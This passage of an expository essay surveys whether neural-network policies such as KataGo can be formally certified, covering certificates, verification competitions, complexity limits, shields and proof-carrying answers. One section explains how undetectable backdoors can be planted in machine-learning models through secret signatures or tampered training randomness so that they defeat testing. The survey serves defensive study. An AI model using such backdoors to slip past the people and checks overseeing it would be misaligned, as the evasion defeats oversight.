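| Lyapunov, *V* | *V* ≥ 0 everywhere. Until the loop reaches its goal, *V*(*s*′) ≤ *V*(*s*) − ε for some fixed ε > 0. | The loop reaches its goal within *V*(*s*₀)/ε steps from the start *s*₀. |
| Supermartingale, *W* | *W* ≥ 0 everywhere. Until the loop reaches its goal, the average of *W*(*s*′) over chance events is at most *W*(*s*) − ε. | The loop reaches its goal with probability 1. |

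The game of 21 stones has both a barrier function and a Lyapunov function, each calculated from the pile after the winning player's move. The barrier function is the pile's remainder on division by 4. It starts at 0, and the policy brings it back to 0 whatever the opponent takes. A pile of one, two or three stones, which would let the opponent win at once, has a remainder above 0. The Lyapunov function is the size of the pile. It starts at 20 and falls by 4 in every round, so the game ends after five rounds.

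*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general supermartingale for tasks that never end. Suppose the specification requires a robot that keeps receiving requests to keep answering them. *W* works like a budget that cannot fall below zero. On average, it must fall by at least ε in every state where a request arrives without an answer, must not rise while nothing happens, and may rise freely when the robot answers. If the robot stopped answering while requests kept arriving forever, it would run out of budget, so the probability of that happening is 0.

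Existing methods for finding such functions do not scale well to large state spaces. Abate and colleagues show that reinforcement learning could supply them, because it already estimates a *value function*, the total future reward that a policy can expect from each state. Let *γ* be the factor, below 1, by which a reward loses value with each step of delay. With suitable rewards, and a limit on the average wait for an answer, the function

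> *W*(*s*) = 1/(1 − *γ*) − (value of *s*)

is a valid certificate for any policy that meets the specification with probability 1. The value rises as an answer gets closer, so *W* falls. Abate and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds, where they could calculate the values exactly. In larger domains the values are only estimates, and someone still has to check the conditions in every state.

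KataGo's value head is an estimate of this kind. It could certify that KataGo wins from the positions it rates as won only if its rating stayed high after every move by KataGo and every reply by the opponent. In the cyclic attack, the rating drops sharply just before the capture, so the value head fails this condition.

Marzari and colleagues write that certificates "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden", because a learned certificate is itself a network that someone has to verify. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues reviewed earlier work on unlimited-time guarantees and found none in similar settings for networks with more than 30 neurons.

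### What the tools could handle in 2026

The annual ARCH-COMP event compares verification tools for closed loops, as VNN-COMP does for single networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools did on 12 tasks, such as keeping a safe distance from the car ahead or bringing a quadrotor to a set height and holding it there. The tasks were the same as in 2025, and the tools proved and refuted essentially the same properties, though one became much faster. No controller has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. Ten of the 12 tasks last ten seconds or less.

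One task uses a smaller version of the vertical collision-avoidance networks. The aircraft start within a band of relative heights only four feet wide, and the tools follow them for ten seconds. The pilot can respond to most advisories with any of three accelerations. The tools cannot efficiently follow every combination of these choices, so they model a pilot who either always picks the middle acceleration or always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together.

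| Initial vertical speed, feet per second | Pilot always picks the middle acceleration | Pilot always picks the worst |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | safe | safe |
| −22.5 | safe | near collision |
| −25.5 | near collision | near collision |
| −28.5 | near collision | near collision |

The second row illustrates how much a result can depend on what the verifier lets the environment do.

Frequent decisions make a task harder to verify, because each decision adds to the error. In one task, a controller balances a pole on a moving cart, acting 50 times a second for ten seconds, or 500 times in all. Only one tool proved the controller correct, and only after the range of starting states was cut to 40 per cent in each of four dimensions, less than 3 per cent of the original volume. In another task, a spacecraft has to respect a speed limit while docking. Its simulated runs look stable, but the sets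 of possible states that one tool calculates keep growing, and no tool has solved the task.

Training can help here, as it does for single networks. In one task, two controllers steer a robot around an obstacle. The first had standard training, and the second learned from sets of nearby states instead of single states. The tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. Designers who can choose the controller can therefore verify more than these limits suggest, but this doesn't help with a controller that someone else has already trained.

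### Why a Go policy resists

KataGo's network is far larger than any of these controllers. The 2022 version has 40 blocks, each with two convolutional layers of 256 channels. That comes to about 47 million weights and, on a full-size board, about 7 million ReLUs. The networks that Teuber and colleagues checked over their whole range have 270 ReLUs. Verifiers have checked an image network with more weights than KataGo's, but only for tiny regions of inputs.

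Even a Go network as small as those in ACAS Xu would be hard to verify, because nobody knows what property the verifier should prove. Local robustness makes no sense in Go. Each point on the board is empty, black or white, so the smallest possible change is a whole stone, and one stone can decide whether a large group lives or dies. The best move should then change too, so a network that always gave the same answer in similar positions would play badly.

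In aircraft collision avoidance, some rules follow from geometry and hold for a whole range of inputs. For example, the system should not report "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead. Go players' rules of thumb have exceptions. It is usually right to rescue a group that is about to be captured, but giving it up can win the game if a move elsewhere is worth more. Telling the exceptions from the mistakes requires working out who wins after each move.

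The natural specification is "never lose a won position". In the notation used for solved games, where *V* is 1 for a position that the player to move can win and −1 for one that this player loses, it becomes

> if *V*(*p*) = 1, then *V*(the position after the policy's move) = −1,

because the opponent moves next. This has the form of a rule about single decisions, but a verifier can use it only if it knows *V*. Computing *V* for full-size Go means solving the game. A verifier could avoid *V* by starting from one position known to be won and following every game to the end, where the rules determine the winner. With 250 possible replies at each of 100 turns, there are about 10^240 such games.

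Bak and Tran could handle infinitely many encounters because aircraft that start in nearly the same state stay close together for a while, so one calculation covers a whole box of states. Their intruder also made no decisions after the start. In Go, two positions that differ by one stone can lead to opposite results, and the opponent chooses again at every turn. Marzari and colleagues mainly survey policies without an opponent, but they say strategic opponents fundamentally change how tractable verification is.

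Search adds another difficulty because KataGo runs its network many times before each move. At 4,096 visits, an exact encoding of one move would need around 30 billion ReLUs, plus the comparisons between branches. A proof about the network alone would not apply to the full system, because search can replace the network's first choice even when it is good.

The most basic problem is that the specification is false for every KataGo version that attackers have defeated after it reached a winning position. Better verifiers would not solve this, because a sound verifier could at most produce another counterexample. A proof would require a different policy, probably one designed to be verified, as seL4 was. It would also require an invariant, a description of a set of positions that includes the start of the game and that the opponent can never force the policy to leave except by losing. Small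 games have such descriptions, but nobody has found one for Go.

### What someone could prove about Go

Weaker properties are feasible to verify. The easiest is that the program never plays an illegal move, since it can check each move against the rules before playing it. This guarantee would rule out every failure of the chess language models described earlier, but it doesn't show whether the program will win.

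In 1976 David Benson published a quick test for groups that the opponent cannot capture even if their owner passes at every turn. A program that never fills the eyes of such a group can never lose it, against any opponent and for the rest of the game. This guarantee covers a whole policy, and its certificate is short. But the rings that cyclic attackers capture fail Benson's test, since otherwise nobody could capture them, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any cyclic attacks.

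Researchers could address those attacks directly by defining a family of cyclic positions and proving that the program defends all of them correctly. They might fix a ring and most of the board, and let 20 points near the ring be empty, black or white. That gives 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, arrangements. A separate solver would work out which moves save the ring in each, and a computer that evaluates 10,000 positions a second could check the network's choices in four days. With 30 free points, the same check would take 650 years. Checking the complete program at 4,096 visits would take about 45 years even with 20 free points. A verifier that covers many positions at once might be faster, but it would first have to find useful bounds for a network of KataGo's size.

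The proof would also need a condition about the rest of the board. In a real game the attacker can play a threat elsewhere and then return to the fight, and if the program answers the threat, the attacker has gained an extra move near the ring. The researchers could assume that both players stay within the 20 points, but a real attacker could still play outside them.

Such a proof would still be useful because it would settle whether the program has learned to defend every arrangement in the family, which training on cyclic positions does not. Each failure found in attempting it would also be a precise example for further training. Passing on families of very different rings would be some evidence that the program had learned a general rule. But attackers beat the nine-round network with small variations on attacks it had already seen, and they could look for a ring just outside the family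 in the same way. The proof would therefore leave the upper limit on the program's exploitability at 1/2, the maximum.

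## Do theorems rule certification out?

Nobody has found an invariant that would certify a Go program. Several well-known theorems appear to make such guarantees impossible, but they rest on assumptions that do not all hold in a domain with complete rules and finitely many states.

### The halting problem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. If such a decider existed, a program could run it on its own code and then do the opposite of what it predicted, so the prediction would be wrong. Rice's theorem extends this to every question about what programs compute, except questions that have the same answer for all programs. So no program can decide whether an arbitrary program ever breaches its specification.

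Both theorems concern programs with unlimited memory. A program with *N* possible states and no further input either reaches a forbidden state within *N* steps or starts to repeat itself and never reaches one. Running it for *N* steps therefore shows whether it ever will. Backward induction answers the same question for a finite game with an opponent. A Go board has finitely many positions and the rules forbid repeating one, so every game ends. A computer could therefore in principle answer every question about a Go program with a fixed amount of memory, but the obstacle is the amount of computation required.

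Even for programs with unlimited memory, the theorems rule out only a method that works for every program. They don't prevent anyone from writing a particular program together with a proof about it.

Some questions about neural networks are undecidable if the networks calculate with exact real numbers. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study ReLU networks, four neurons wide, that receive their own output as their next input, much like a policy in a closed loop. They ask whether any starting point in a given region ever leads to a forbidden region. The question gets harder as the permitted number of steps grows, and it is undecidable with no limit on the steps, because a single real number has infinitely many digits and can serve as a computer's unlimited memory. On a physical machine that stores each of the four numbers in 64 bits, the question is decidable again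 because the loop has at most 2^256 states, but that is about 10^77, too many to check one by one.

### What NP-completeness leaves open

A yes-or-no problem is in the class *NP* if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The *NP-complete* problems are the hardest in the class. A fast method for one would give a fast method for all, and most experts believe none exists. For a neural network, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether any permitted input breaks the property, and the certificate is an input that does.

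Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows how a network can encode a hard puzzle. The puzzle is a list of *m* clauses, each of which joins three conditions with "or", and the task is to find a setting of the variables that satisfies every clause. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the values of a clause's three conditions, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For each clause, the network computes

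> ⅔ × [ReLU(*a* − ½) + ReLU(*b* − ½) + ReLU(*c* − ½)] − ReLU((*a* + *b* + *c*)/3 − ⅓).

This is 0 if all three conditions are false. If one, two or three are true, it is ⅓ − 0, ⅔ − ⅓ or 1 − ⅔, all of which equal ⅓. Soltanalian proves that values between 0 and 1 never produce a higher total. The sum over all clauses can therefore reach *m*/3 only if some setting satisfies the whole list. A verifier that could always quickly determine whether the output stays below *m*/3 would therefore solve every such puzzle.

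This network has only one hidden layer, so verification is hard even for shallow networks. Bournez and colleagues show that it is also hard for narrow ones. The hard cases don't depend on precisely chosen weights either. Soltanalian adds random noise to every weight, with a standard deviation of 1/2048, and proves that no exact verifier is fast on average for all the resulting networks, unless randomised programs can solve every problem in NP quickly. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), the problem is even harder if the proof has to cover every combination of weights within a tolerance, as it would for analog chips.

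All these results concern the worst case as networks grow. They imply that every fast verifier fails on some networks, but not that it fails on any particular one. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and the ACAS Xu networks are no longer hard to verify. Developers can also avoid hard cases by choosing a network that is easy to verify, such as one with a built-in limit on how fast its output changes.

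NP-completeness also affects the length of proofs. A counterexample is short, but there is no obvious short way to prove that none exists. If every safe network had a proof of safety that a computer could check in polynomial time, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt. So for some networks, even the shortest proof of safety is probably far too long to write down.

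### Go on larger boards

Complexity theorists study Go on boards of every size, because on a single board the difficulty of a problem is just a fixed number. They ask how hard it is to decide who wins from a given position. The answer depends on the rule about repetition, as the results reviewed by Bläser and Czerner (2026), in *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History*, show:

| Repetition rule | Difficulty of deciding who wins |
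|---|---|
| Japanese: a player may not immediately retake a single stone, but longer cycles are allowed | EXP-complete: among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time |
| Superko: no earlier position may recur; only the current position is given | At least PSPACE-hard, which means as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory; the exact difficulty is unknown |
| Superko, with the history of the game given in compact form | EXPSPACE-complete: among the hardest problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory |

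The first result needs no unproved assumption. Mathematicians have proved that no EXP-complete problem has a polynomial-time solution.

Forbidding repetition makes every game finite, but it can make the winner harder to determine, because the legal moves depend on all earlier positions. A game can last exponentially long, so listing its past positions may take too much space. Bläser and Czerner therefore supply the history as a small circuit that takes any board position and outputs whether it has already occurred. They prove that determining the winner is EXPSPACE-complete, which is the first progress on this question in more than 40 years.

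These results don't establish how hard the standard board is. Othello is PSPACE-complete on boards of general size, but Takizawa solved the ordinary 8-by-8 game. A short argument also proves that the first player wins Hex from an empty board of any size, although Hex is PSPACE-complete. Hardness proofs use positions constructed to encode logical puzzles. A policy has to handle only the positions that can arise when it chooses half the moves, and it may be able to avoid the difficult ones.

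The repetition rule does affect real boards, however. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) reports that the first player wins by 12 points on the 4-by-7 board with best play. Under the simpler rule used by an earlier solver, the first player captures everything and wins by 28. The earlier solver's published line of best play fails under superko at White's 26th move, because White has a better reply, after which Black would need a recapture that superko forbids. A policy correctly proven to win all 28 points under the simpler rule would therefore break its specification if this one rule changed.

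Superko also makes proofs hard to reuse, since a move that wins after one sequence of play may be illegal after another. Kharma and Schintke found conditions under which a stored proof remains valid. The main one is that the winner never has to create a board that has already occurred. Without this reuse, their program needed about 6,000 times as much search on the 3-by-7 board. They point out that nobody yet knows how to turn such history-dependent proofs into certificates an outsider could check.

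### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

Some theorems seem to show that every image classifier must have adversarial examples. The argument in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) is geometric:

1. Pick a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of all possible inputs. The other labels then cover at least half.
2. Extend the region covered by the other labels by a distance ε in every direction. In a space with many dimensions, the extended region covers almost everything, because most of the volume lies close to any surface that cuts the space in two.
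3. A member of the class is safe only in the small part that remains.

For inputs whose values all lie between 0 and 1, the share of the class that the classifier either mislabels or would mislabel after a change of straight-line length ε is at least

> 1 − *U* × e^(−2πε²)/(2πε).

*U* measures how concentrated the class is. It equals 1 if the class is spread evenly over all possible inputs, and 2 if it is spread evenly over half of them. With *U* = 2 and ε = 0.5, the share is at least 87 per cent.

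Whether 0.5 is a small change depends on the number of inputs. In an image with 3,072 colour values, an adversary can cover that distance by changing each value by less than 1 per cent of its range. In an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, the adversary would have to change each by 22 per cent of its range if all changed equally. That puts the intruder in a very different position, and the advisory may well need to change. The theorem therefore holds for a domain with few inputs but does not rule out certifying it.

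It may not apply to real photographs either, because they are far from evenly spread, and the formula gives no guarantee if *U* is large enough. Shafahi and colleagues also show that enlarging images of handwritten digits by repeating every pixel adds thousands of inputs without making the task fundamentally less robust. They conclude that the question in their title is "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the adversary's strength and the measure of distance.

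Go has 361 inputs, so it might seem more exposed. Another of their theorems counts how many inputs an adversary changes. If up to *k* of *n* inputs may change, the share is at least

> 1 − 2*U* × e^(−*k*²/*n*).

The theorem covers Go boards if each input's range is divided into thirds that stand for empty, black and white. Suppose a program labels half of all arrangements "won". With *n* = 361, *k* = 50 and *U* = 2, changing at most 50 points can turn at least 99.6 per cent of those arrangements into ones that are mislabelled or labelled "lost".

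But the same is true of a perfect player's labels, which are all correct. The altered positions really are lost. Under the theorem, any nearby change of label counts as an error. That makes sense for photographs, where a tiny change doesn't alter what is pictured. In a game, the rules determine the correct label for each position separately.

*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) offers a related explanation that does concern real mistakes. It attributes adversarial examples to high dimension combined with a small but non-zero error rate. If a Go program misjudged one arrangement in a thousand, then by the same geometry more than 99.8 per cent of all arrangements would be at most 70 changed points away from a misjudged one. A low error rate is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. But an opponent cannot edit the board and has to reach the bad position through legal moves, with the program replying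 each time. The argument also does not apply to a policy that makes no errors, such as one from a solved game.

### Undetectable backdoors

A network's trainer may be the adversary. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that buys a loan-approval program from a dishonest trainer, who keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can change a few unimportant digits of any application to get it approved. The paper presents two kinds of backdoor.

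The first works with any classifier and relies on digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature. A tester who can only submit inputs and see the outputs has no practical way to find any input on which the altered classifier differs from the original.

The second backdoor works for some simple networks, including one type with a single layer of ReLUs. The trainer runs the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the method's random numbers. Even a tester who sees all the weights and data can't detect the backdoor without solving problems that cryptographers believe are intractable.

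If a training method that always produces perfectly robust classifiers can be given an undetectable backdoor, a dishonest trainer can produce a classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from a perfectly robust one, but that has an adversarial example close to every input. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a "significant theoretical roadblock" to certifying robustness.

The result rules out a fast certifier that correctly sorts all classifiers into robust and non-robust. A fast verifier can still be sound and never approve the backdoored classifier, but because it cannot distinguish that classifier from the robust one, it must almost always refuse to certify the robust one too.

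So if a fast, sound verifier approves most of the networks that a training method produces, nobody can plant a backdoor of this kind in that method without risking detection. For example, if a network has a built-in limit on how fast its output changes, a short calculation covers every small change to the input, including changes made with a secret key. The theorem doesn't rule out slow methods such as branch and bound either, because it applies only to testers with limited computing power. Nor does it rule out exhaustive checks in small domains, since a check of all 4,520 tic-tac-toe positions includes any position that triggers the backdoor.

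The result is a much bigger problem for approval based on tests or on an expert's inspection of the weights. A regulator could see excellent results on every test and still approve a backdoored network. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest some defences that don't require finding the backdoor. The customer can supply the random numbers used in training and demand a proof that the training ran correctly, though this doesn't help a customer who also relies on the trainer's expertise. Randomised smoothing can neutralise a backdoor if the customer knows how large a change to the input the backdoor needs. Further training may not help, because a trainer can build the signature-based backdoor to survive it.

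The theorem depends on cryptography, which AI has recently begun to weaken. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their unreleased models had found flaws in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers (Anthropic, 2026). Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that a separate theoretical attack slightly weakens the mathematics behind two of those newer standards. Neither discovery appears to undermine the backdoor theorem, because its first construction needs only one signature scheme to remain secure.

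### Networks that are easy to certify

There are also positive theorems. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader et al., 2019) proves that for any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, some ReLU network approximates the function as closely as desired and also suits interval propagation. This fast method normally gives loose limits on a network's output, but for this network, its limits on every box of inputs are close to the function's true minimum and maximum.

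The way a network is written therefore matters as much as the function it computes. In one of the paper's examples, two networks compute the same function, and the task is to prove that the output stays between −0.25 and 1.25. Interval propagation gives limits of 0 and 1.5 for one network, which are too loose to prove this, and limits of 0 and 1 for the other, which prove it. Loose bounds for one network are not evidence that its task is impossible to certify.

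But the theorem doesn't provide a practical way to train such a network. The construction in its proof adds up bumps that each cover a small part of the input space. With ten bumps along each input, a function of five inputs needs 100,000 bumps, and a function of 3,072 inputs needs 10^3072. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the theorem to networks without ReLUs and finds that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can construct these networks in general.

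For Go, existence was never in doubt, because a large enough network could store a complete solution of the game.

### What AI provers change

AI systems have made proofs much faster to find. In November 2026 they proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A better prover can find a proof faster, but it cannot write one shorter than the shortest that exists.

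This limit could be decisive for Go. A checker that confirmed a million lines a second would confirm about 3 × 10^13 in a year. A proof by search would have to cover about 10^85 positions, on the square-root estimate given earlier. Kharma and Schintke found that the search grows roughly tenfold for every two or three points added to the board. They estimate that the 6-by-6 board would take about 50 days on one of their large machines. At that rate, a program a thousand times faster could handle six to nine more points, but the full board has 325 more points than the 6-by-6 board.

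According to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), the logician Kurt Gödel considered in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann what would follow if a machine could find a proof of length *n* in about *n* or *n*² steps. His question became the problem of whether P equals NP, which is still open, although AI systems have proved an algebraic version of P ≠ NP. Even if P equaled NP, only short proofs would become easy to find.

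Certifying perfect play on the full board therefore depends on whether it has a short proof, which nobody knows. A huge number of positions doesn't rule one out. Under Tromp and Taylor's rules, for example, a short argument like the one for Hex shows that the second player cannot force a win. Suppose the second player had a winning policy, including an answer to an opening pass. Passing back would end the game in a tie, so the answer must be a stone on some point. But the first player could have opened on that point and then followed the same policy with the colours swapped. Both players could then force a win, which is impossible. This argument covers all 10^170 positions, but it provides no policy to certify. It also fails in tournament play, where the second player gets extra points as compensation.

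Complexity theory limits such shortcuts. If every won position on every size of board had a short, easily checked certificate under Japanese rules, NP would equal EXP, which few experts believe. So some positions probably have only very long proofs, but the theory doesn't establish whether the empty 19-by-19 board is one of them.

People's failure to find a short proof is weak evidence that none exists. In October 2026 an OpenAI model settled whether Landau–Siegel zeros exist, a question in number theory that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. Its proof was eight pages long, and the mathematician Ben Green later cut it to five, as 新智元 reports in *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026).

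Small Go boards give some reason for doubt. On boards with a single row of 9 to 15 points, the first player's winning margins are 0, 1, 2, 2, 0, 1 and 2, which suggests a rule as simple as the one about multiples of 4 in the game of 21 stones. Under that rule, the margin on 16 points would be 2, but Kharma and Schintke calculated that it is 1.

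## Can the guarantee rest on what surrounds the network?

A developer who cannot prove anything useful about a large network can build a smaller component around it and prove something about the component instead. That proof holds whatever the network does. The component can block unsafe actions, require a proof with each answer, replace the network with a simpler policy, or limit which inputs can influence the network's actions.

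### Computing a safe set

A *shield* is a separately verified component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions of a learned policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield that either comes before the policy and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from, or comes after the policy and replaces only its unsafe actions with safe ones. A shield placed after the policy also works once training has finished, and the policy needs no information about the shield.

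The difficulty is deciding which actions are unsafe, because an action can make a disaster unavoidable several steps before it happens. For example, a boat is on a stretch of river divided into five rows and five columns. Row A runs along the bank, where there is no current. Each turn, the boat can move one row toward or away from the bank, or stay where it is. If it is then outside row A, an adversary decides whether the current carries it one column downstream. The specification is that the boat never goes over the waterfall beyond column 5.

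Backward induction finds the squares from which the boat can always stay safe:

1. Start with all 25 squares.
2. Remove every square from which, whatever the boat does, the adversary can send it over the waterfall or onto a square already removed.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to remove.

The table shows the round in which each square goes.

| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
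|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (bank) | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| B | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| C | safe | safe | safe | safe | round 1 |
| D | safe | safe | safe | round 2 | round 1 |
| E | safe | safe | round 3 | round 2 | round 1 |

Square C5 is removed first because the boat can get only as far as B5 before the current carries it over. B5 is safe because the boat can reach the bank from there in one move. D4 is removed in the second round because the current can carry the boat from there into column 5 while it is still at least two rows from the bank.

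The 19 remaining squares form the safe set *W*. In the notation used earlier for closed loops, *W* is the largest set of safe states in which

> for every *s* in *W* there is an action *a* such that, for every permitted *w*, *F*(*s*, *a*, *w*) is in *W*.

The shield allows action *a* in state *s* only if *F*(*s*, *a*, *w*) is in *W* for every permitted *w*. At D3, it allows only a move toward the bank. A cruder monitor that blocked only moves that could take the boat straight over the waterfall would let it wait at D3 and drift to D4, where no later correction could save it.

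Let *c* be the boat's column and *d* its distance from the bank in rows. The boat needs *d* moves to reach the bank, and the current can carry it downstream after every move except the last. The safe set is therefore exactly the positions where *c* + *d* is at most 6.

*W* is an invariant. Teuber and colleagues had to prove that the actions of each of their collision-avoidance networks stayed inside the invariant. A shield forces the actions to stay inside, so nobody has to prove anything about the network.

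Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in one to two litres a second, up to one litre a second flows out, and the valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds. A learning program works the valve and tries to save energy, although nobody knows exactly how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The shield stops the program from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because up to six more could flow in before the valve can close again.

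Alshiekh and colleagues computed this shield by solving a 602-state game that doesn't include the heater's energy use. The game's size depends only on the specification and a coarse model of the tank, so a larger network would not make the shield harder to compute.

The shield provably prevents every breach and blocks an action only if the modelled environment could turn it into a breach. Both results hold only while the real tank behaves as the model allows. If the tank does something the model excludes, such as when a pipe bursts, the construction counts the game as won and the guarantee no longer applies.

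### Backup controllers

Control engineers used a similar arrangement before neural networks became common. In the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, a complex controller runs the system while a simple, verified one stands by. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller can't recover it. For the boat, the backup could be "row to the bank", and the monitor would check that *c* + *d* will still be at most 6 after the next move and any drift.

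Analysing one backup policy is often much easier than solving the whole game, but it may give a smaller safe set, because a better policy might recover from more states.

The standards body ASTM International describes this method for aircraft in its practice F3269 and calls it *run-time assurance*. The method aims to satisfy regulators mainly with evidence about the monitor, the switch and the backup, so that less evidence is needed about the complex function. That could suit learned components, which European rules keep out of the most critical functions.

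A monitor still needs accurate information about the system's state. MCAS was also an automatic correction system, and false sensor readings made it dangerous. An adversary who can falsify a monitor's sensor readings might make it override a safe action or miss a dangerous one.

### What a shield permits

A Go program with a shield against illegal moves would still lose to the cyclic attack, because all its moves in those games are legal. A shield that blocked losing moves would need the set of all won positions as its safe set, and nobody can compute that set for full-size Go. Chess endgame tablebases already provide such a set for positions with few pieces.

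A basic shield also cannot make a policy do anything useful. Manganaris and colleagues describe an office robot that must stay out of the conference room while the room is busy, and must keep visiting two offices forever. A shield can block the step into the conference room. But if the robot never leaves the storeroom, it neglects the offices without taking any step that a shield could block. *Follow the STARs* (2025) presents shields for a wider class of specifications that includes recurring tasks like these visits.

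Supporters of shields can reply that many deployments need only a guarantee of safety. If the tank's program wastes energy, the owner gets a larger bill and ordinary tests will reveal the problem, but no adversary should be able to make the tank overflow. It makes sense to prove worst-case guarantees against the few intolerable outcomes and measure average performance for everything else. Go doesn't allow this division because losing is the only kind of failure.

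The reply is less convincing if an adversary benefits from making the system useless. The boat can never move upstream, so whenever it leaves the bank the adversary can push it one column closer to the waterfall. After at most four pushes it is in column 5, where the shield makes it return to the bank and never lets it leave again. The boat is then safe, as promised, but can't do any work.

A delivery robot in that position can wait for help, but an aircraft has to land before its fuel runs out, so its specification has to cover fuel as well as collisions. A shield cannot help when no safe action exists, which may happen if a faster aircraft is trying to hit a drone.

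### Answers that come with a proof

A shield needs a model of the environment because it judges actions by their consequences. If a network instead produces answers and supplies a proof with each one, a checker can judge the answers directly. In *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in 1996, an operating system publishes rules for programs, such as which memory they may use. The supplier of a program attaches a proof that it follows the rules, and the operating system checks the proof before running the program. The supplier need not be trustworthy, and could be a language model.

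Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*, apply the idea to individual answers. Their *self-proving models* have to convince a fixed checker, which may question the model before it decides. Slides from a course at MIT list what the checker needs:

- *Completeness:* an honest prover can always convince it of a correct answer.
- *Soundness:* no prover can convince it of a wrong answer with a probability above some small δ.
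- *Efficiency:* it runs in polynomial time and exchanges only a few short messages.

Repetition makes δ smaller. If a lying prover has a one-half chance of passing each round, its chance of passing twenty independent rounds is less than one in a million.

In an earlier version of the paper, *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, the researchers trained a transformer to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove each result. One possible proof that *g* is the greatest common divisor of *a* and *b* is a pair of whole numbers *x* and *y*, which may be negative, such that

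> *xa* + *yb* = *g*.

The checker confirms that *xa* + *yb* = *g* and that *g* divides both numbers. Every common divisor of *a* and *b* also divides *xa* + *yb*, so none can be larger than *g*. For 252 and 198, the answer 18 could come with 4 and −5, because 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. No pair lets a wrong answer pass both checks, so in this case δ is 0.

The model's guarantee is weaker than the checker's because it covers only inputs drawn from a given distribution, on which the model has a high probability of answering correctly and proving its answer. An adversary can choose other inputs, on which the model may fail to prove anything, but the checker will still accept a wrong answer only with probability δ. The user may therefore get no accepted answer and needs a fallback, much as a shield needs a safe action to substitute.

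Someone also has to write a checker for every task. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that self-proving models rely on hand-crafted checkers, and studies learned ones. Learned checkers could cover tasks that nobody can define exactly, but showing that they are sound would again require proving something about a network. Even hand-written checkers can contain bugs, as proof assistants can.

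For some games, a checker can question a prover instead of reading an impossibly long proof. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that a polynomial-time checker can verify any claim in the class PSPACE this way, if the prover is powerful enough. This includes claims about who wins from a given position in Hex or Othello, on boards of any size. But as far as anyone knows, answering the questions correctly takes as much work as solving the position. KataGo can't do this for full-size Go, so the checker would reject its claims.

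### Decision trees that copy a network

If a policy is simple enough, a verifier can analyse it directly, and a network can help produce it. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, train *decision trees* to copy networks. A decision tree picks an action by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about the state, such as whether a ball is to the left of the paddle. Their method, VIPER, works in rounds:

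1. Let the latest tree play, and record the states it reaches. In the first round, the network plays instead.
2. Add these states to the training data, together with the action the network would choose in each.
3. Train a new tree, with more weight on states where a mistake would be costly.

Let *V*(*s*) be the total future reward if the network acts in state *s*, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) the total if action *a* comes first and the network takes over afterwards. The weight is

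> *V*(*s*) − min over *a* of *Q*(*s*, *a*).

If every action in a state leads to the same reward, that state's weight is zero, so training doesn't add questions to the tree to handle it. Trees trained this way were about a tenth the size of those from the older, unweighted method.

Bastani and colleagues proved that a decision tree with 31 nodes never loses a simplified version of the video game Pong. The player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to keep a ball in play, and a wall replaces the opponent. The screen is 20 units high, and the ball moves up or down by at least one unit per step. A ball that starts in the upper half should therefore return there within 40 steps, unless the paddle misses it.

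Five numbers describe the state, and they change by linear rules within each of a limited number of regions. A solver could therefore check every starting state in the upper half at once, over 40 steps. The same proof applies again each time the ball returns to the upper half, so it covers a game of any length.

The solver first found a counterexample, a starting state from which the tree missed the ball. The researchers fixed the problem by making the paddle slightly longer, so the proof covers a slightly easier game than the original. An engineer who is still designing a machine can make this kind of change, but can't change the rules of Go or the speed of an intruder's aircraft.

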